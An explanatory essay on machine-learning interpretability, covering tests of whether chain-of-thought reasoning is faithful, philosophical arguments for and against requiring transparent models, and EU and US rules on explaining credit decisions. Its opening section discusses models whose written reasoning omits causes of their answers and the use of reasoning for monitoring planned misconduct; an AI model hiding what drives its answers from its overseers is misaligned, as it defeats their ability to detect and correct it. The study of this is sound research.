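A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left out a known cause, but not whether the steps it included affected the answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 by comparing how small changes to the input affected the model's prediction with how they affected its written reasoning. The scores were above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means the reasoning completely accounts for the prediction and 1 means it doesn't account for it at all. This method covers only very small changes, so it may miss the effect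 of deleting or altering a whole step.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took that approach, inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affected what followed. It found that the text's causal role depends on the task's difficulty. This fits a limitation Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything down. On a harder problem, a model may need the text to reach the answer, which would make important steps harder to leave out. Even then, a reader may not be able to tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the apparent importance of steps with their actual importance, and cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

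A chain of thought can also help predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't fully explain the causes. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Reasoning that matches later actions gives someone monitoring the model for planned misconduct a chance to intervene. It is less useful to someone who was refused a loan and needs to know whether the text left out a cause.

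Developers can train models to do better on tests of faithfulness, for example by rewarding reasoning that helps readers predict what the model will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method improves one measure, and that the gains may not carry over to others. A model trained to mention planted hints might still omit influences that its training didn't cover.

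## Whether and when inspectability should be required

Rudin's advice to use transparent models for serious decisions assumes that people need to see how a model works. Several philosophers doubt that this should be a general requirement. They argue that a lender or hospital can often get what it needs in other ways, mainly by testing the model.

### Pursuing the goal directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) objects that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem rules out other ways of reaching that end.

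The objection about meaning is weaker than it was in 2020, because several of the criteria now have exact definitions, although anyone writing a rule must still choose between them. The argument about ends is more persuasive. For example, a lender can look for discrimination by comparing how often it refuses people from different groups who have similar records, without reading the model's weights. This can work better than reading the model, since a model with a flat curve for race may still discriminate through postcode.

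Testing serves some purposes better than others. Mittelstadt lists seven practical purposes of interpretability and transparency, including finding bias, debugging models and enabling people to exercise their legal rights. A test that compares results across groups can reveal bias, but it doesn't show why a lender refused a particular applicant.

Looking inside a model may not help that applicant either. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes the paper's comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons fired. The description could be correct without giving a reason for the answer. Similarly, the loan formula shows that age affected the score, but not whether the lender is justified in counting it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning concepts such as interpretability, and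 Pedeferri still thinks explanations help people check algorithms and understand decisions made about them.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London draws an analogy with medicine, where doctors have relied on evidence that a drug helps even when they didn't know how it worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. When London wrote in 2019, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and were still uncertain how it worked.

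Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. London thinks a hospital also puts patients at risk when it chooses a less accurate model for its simplicity, and calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". If a simple model detects 90% of cancers and an opaque one 95%, the simple one misses 50 more people for every 1,000 who have the disease.

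London would have regulators approve each model, however accurate, only for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would first test the model on varied data and compare it with current practice in a trial, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

On London's view, the pneumonia model was right that asthmatics were less likely to die, given the care they normally received. The mistake would have been to use it for a different task, deciding who needed that care. London is right about this, but the hospital still has to discover that the model is unsuitable for that task. A trial might reveal this only after doctors had sent asthmatics home, whereas the researchers in the 1990s noticed the problem beforehand because they could read the rule.

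London's critics reply that an accurate prediction only helps a patient if a doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts the advice. A less accurate model that people understand could therefore lead to better health, and always preferring accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice. Trials that measure patients' health, and not only the model's accuracy, could settle which kind of model is better for a particular hospital and task.

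### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018) offers a general theory of why people can trust the results of computer simulations that they cannot check step by step. It begins with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of *epistemic opacity*, by which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek take knowing the steps to mean being able to access and check each one. Large simulations have too many steps for any human to do this.

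Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can follow all of it. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck.

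They describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation*. Verification checks that the program carries out the mathematics correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
- *Robustness analysis*, which tests whether different models of the same thing agree.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

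For the loan model, verification would catch a program that rounds incomes down, and validation would compare predicted repayments with actual ones. Unlike standard reliabilists, Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for trusting the checks. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory to algorithms in general. The theory is harder to apply to machine learning than to many simulations. A simulation of a bridge uses equations that engineers already have good reason to believe, so verification connects its results to an established theory. Verifying a trained model only shows that the program applies the parameters found in training, so validation has to provide most of the evidence.

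The people who rely on a model also need evidence that it is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that they can't responsibly assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Even if a model is reliable, a loan officer who uses it may have no reason to think so.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

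Scientists also use models to understand phenomena. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to this is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moving any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. The board became segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but it only shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that such preferences affect where people there move.

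Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Model | What it predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | extensive, since doctors already know that appearance matters |
| Deep patient | future illnesses, from medical records | partial, since it seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests |
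| Face classifier | sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | very weak for the biological theory its creators hoped to support |

Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, a face classifier could tell which was which 91% of the time. This accuracy provided little support for the theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation, because the classifier used grooming and the way people pose for dating sites, which are unrelated to that theory.

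The comparison shows that opacity alone can't explain why people learn more from some models than from others. To judge the link between a model and the phenomenon it models, though, people still need some knowledge of what the model uses, so the comparison doesn't show that transparency is unnecessary. Sullivan accepts this, and thinks that indirect methods such as saliency maps can provide enough of this knowledge. For example, a saliency map can show that a classifier meant to tell dogs from wolves is relying on snow.

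Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that how transparent a model must be depends on *inductive risk*, the harm that could follow from wrongly accepting a conclusion. Greater risk requires both a more transparent model and better evidence from outside it.

### What tests can miss

A test provides evidence only about conditions like those it covered. Suppose a melanoma classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 photographs. Its true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because a classifier with that error rate would have a 5% chance of passing. If only 30 of the photographs show a certain skin type, the error rate for that type could be nearly 10%. The classifier in Sullivan's example was trained mostly on images of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.

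Lenders' records also don't show the mistakes that harm refused applicants. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, it finds out which of the 700 repay, but not how many of the 300 it refused would have repaid. It could approve some of the 300 at random to find out, but it would probably lose money on those loans.

Humphreys objects to reliabilism on the grounds that even a process with an excellent record can make a terrible mistake. If facial recognition software used to identify suspects is nearly always right, one wrong identification hardly changes its error rate but could send an innocent person to prison. That person needs grounds to contest the identification, and evidence that the software is generally reliable would count against their case.

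These grounds don't always require a transparent model. Suppose a clerk types an income of 4 instead of 40 for the 30-year-old applicant. The score falls from 0.2 to −1.6, and the lender refuses the loan. To catch the error, the applicant only needs to see the recorded income and know that income counts. An applicant who objects to the use of age needs to know that the model uses it, and a court may need to know how.

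Some faults are also much easier to find by looking at the mechanism. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could do well on any test with images from the same hospitals. A test at other hospitals might show that it was less accurate there, but someone would still have to look for the cause.

### A mole and a loan

How much these replies matter depends on the decision. Compare a melanoma classifier with the loan model:

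| | Melanoma classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone learn the right answer later? | usually, from a biopsy or follow-up | only for approved applicants |
| Do people change their behaviour to get a better result? | hardly ever | often |
| Is accuracy enough? | nearly, if it holds for every group of patients | no, since the law limits which features a lender may use |
| What might a person do with reasons? | ask for another examination | correct a record, contest the decision or apply again |

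A hospital can reasonably use an opaque melanoma classifier that has done well in independent trials, for the kinds of patients and cameras those trials covered. If it buys a different kind of camera or begins to treat a different population, it needs new evidence. Requiring transparency could lead to more deaths if the transparent alternative missed more cancers.

The case for requiring reasons is much stronger for loans. Lenders learn little from tests about their wrongful refusals, and applicants can use an explanation in several ways. Requiring reasons is also likely to sacrifice little performance, because transparent models often match opaque ones on tabular data.

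Two works on medicine also reject a single rule for every system. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem insofar as it prevents a model from working in new settings or worsens the decisions doctors make with it. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

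### European law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 13 requires the *provider*, who develops such a system, to make its operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, so a lender that builds its own model is both. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 13 does not require a model whose calculations a person could work through, and it does not give applicants a right to any information.

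This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards for complying with it were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

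Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision if a deployer used the output of certain high-risk systems to make it, it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even if a human, such as a loan officer, has the final say, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

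It is less clear when applicants can start using Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Omnibus delayed only certain obligations and left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 in place. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it already applies. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027.

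The loan model may also be too simple to fall under the AI Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some systems that use established methods such as logistic regression. It is debatable how far this exclusion extends to credit scoring. If it covers the loan model, the Act would regulate a lender's neural network but not its three-parameter formula.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to either model. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because, according to Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment, she was not creditworthy enough.

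The Court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

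The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is more specific about loans. Its rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitle consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to have a person review the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before deep learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons specifically. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that no principal reason may be left out. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

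The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, stated in a 2022 circular that using complex algorithms does not exempt lenders from it. The duty comes from the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular's current weight. A lender may use a neural network only if it can accurately identify the principal reasons for each refusal.

The commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. For the refused 20-year-old with an income of 40, suppose the average applicant is 40 years old with an income of 50, and those who only just qualified average 35 years old with an income of 32.

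| Points compared with | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Age is the main reason by either method, but income counts against the applicant only when the applicant is compared with everyone. Two lenders using the same model could therefore send this applicant different reasons, and both would be acting lawfully.

### What the standards bodies mean

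Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and documents from NIST define many of the same terms. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO/IEC 22989, the main ISO standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. It calls a system transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about it, such as its data sources, limitations and design choices. A thoroughly documented neural network could be transparent by this definition even if nobody understood how it worked. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems, instead defines transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and data.

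NIST's AI risk management framework distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in a system, from explainability and interpretability. A separate 2021 NIST document sets out four principles for explainable AI. A system should provide reasons for its outputs, and those reasons should be accurate and make sense to their intended audience. The system should also operate only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

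### The rules applied to the loan model

Suppose the lender either publishes its formula, with the units and the threshold, or tells each refused applicant the main factors that counted against them. The table is based on the assumption that each rule applies to the loan model.

| Rule or definition | Formula | Main factors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | lets trained staff interpret a score, but they also need the instructions | not enough |
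| AI Act, Article 86 | not enough | enough if the lender also explains the model's role |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | probably not enough | probably enough if the lender also explains how the data affected the result |
| US Regulation B | not enough | enough if accurate and specific to the applicant |
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | enough for readers who can use it | enough |
| NIST's four principles | not enough | not enough |

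The GDPR entry for the formula is uncertain because the Court ruled out a *complex* formula, and this one has only three parameters. Many applicants still couldn't use it to work out why the lender refused them. A safer letter would tell the 20-year-old that the lender used an age of 20 and an income of 40, and that an age of 25 or an income of 44 would have been enough for approval.

The lender's original letter mentioned only the income of 44. That statement is true, but age lowered the score more than income did, so in the United States the letter would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. American law also allows a lender to use age in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against applicants aged 62 or over. The loan model gives older people more points, so it could qualify if the lender had evidence that it is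 statistically sound.

A standard list of everything the model uses would not satisfy Regulation B either. A 60-year-old with an income of 5 scores −0.35 and is refused, but their age raised their score, so a letter giving "age and income" as the reasons would be wrong about age.

Disclosing the formula or the factors would not satisfy NIST's principle about operating conditions. The 80-year-old with no income would still get a loan, however clearly the lender explained the decision. To satisfy the principle, the lender would have to limit which cases the model may decide and send the others to a loan officer.

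If the lender replaced the loan model with a neural network, publishing the formula would not help applicants, but a list of main factors could still satisfy most of these rules. The lender would have to get the list from a post-hoc explanation, and the order of the factors could depend on how the lender had encoded age or income. Applicants could not check the list without access to the network.
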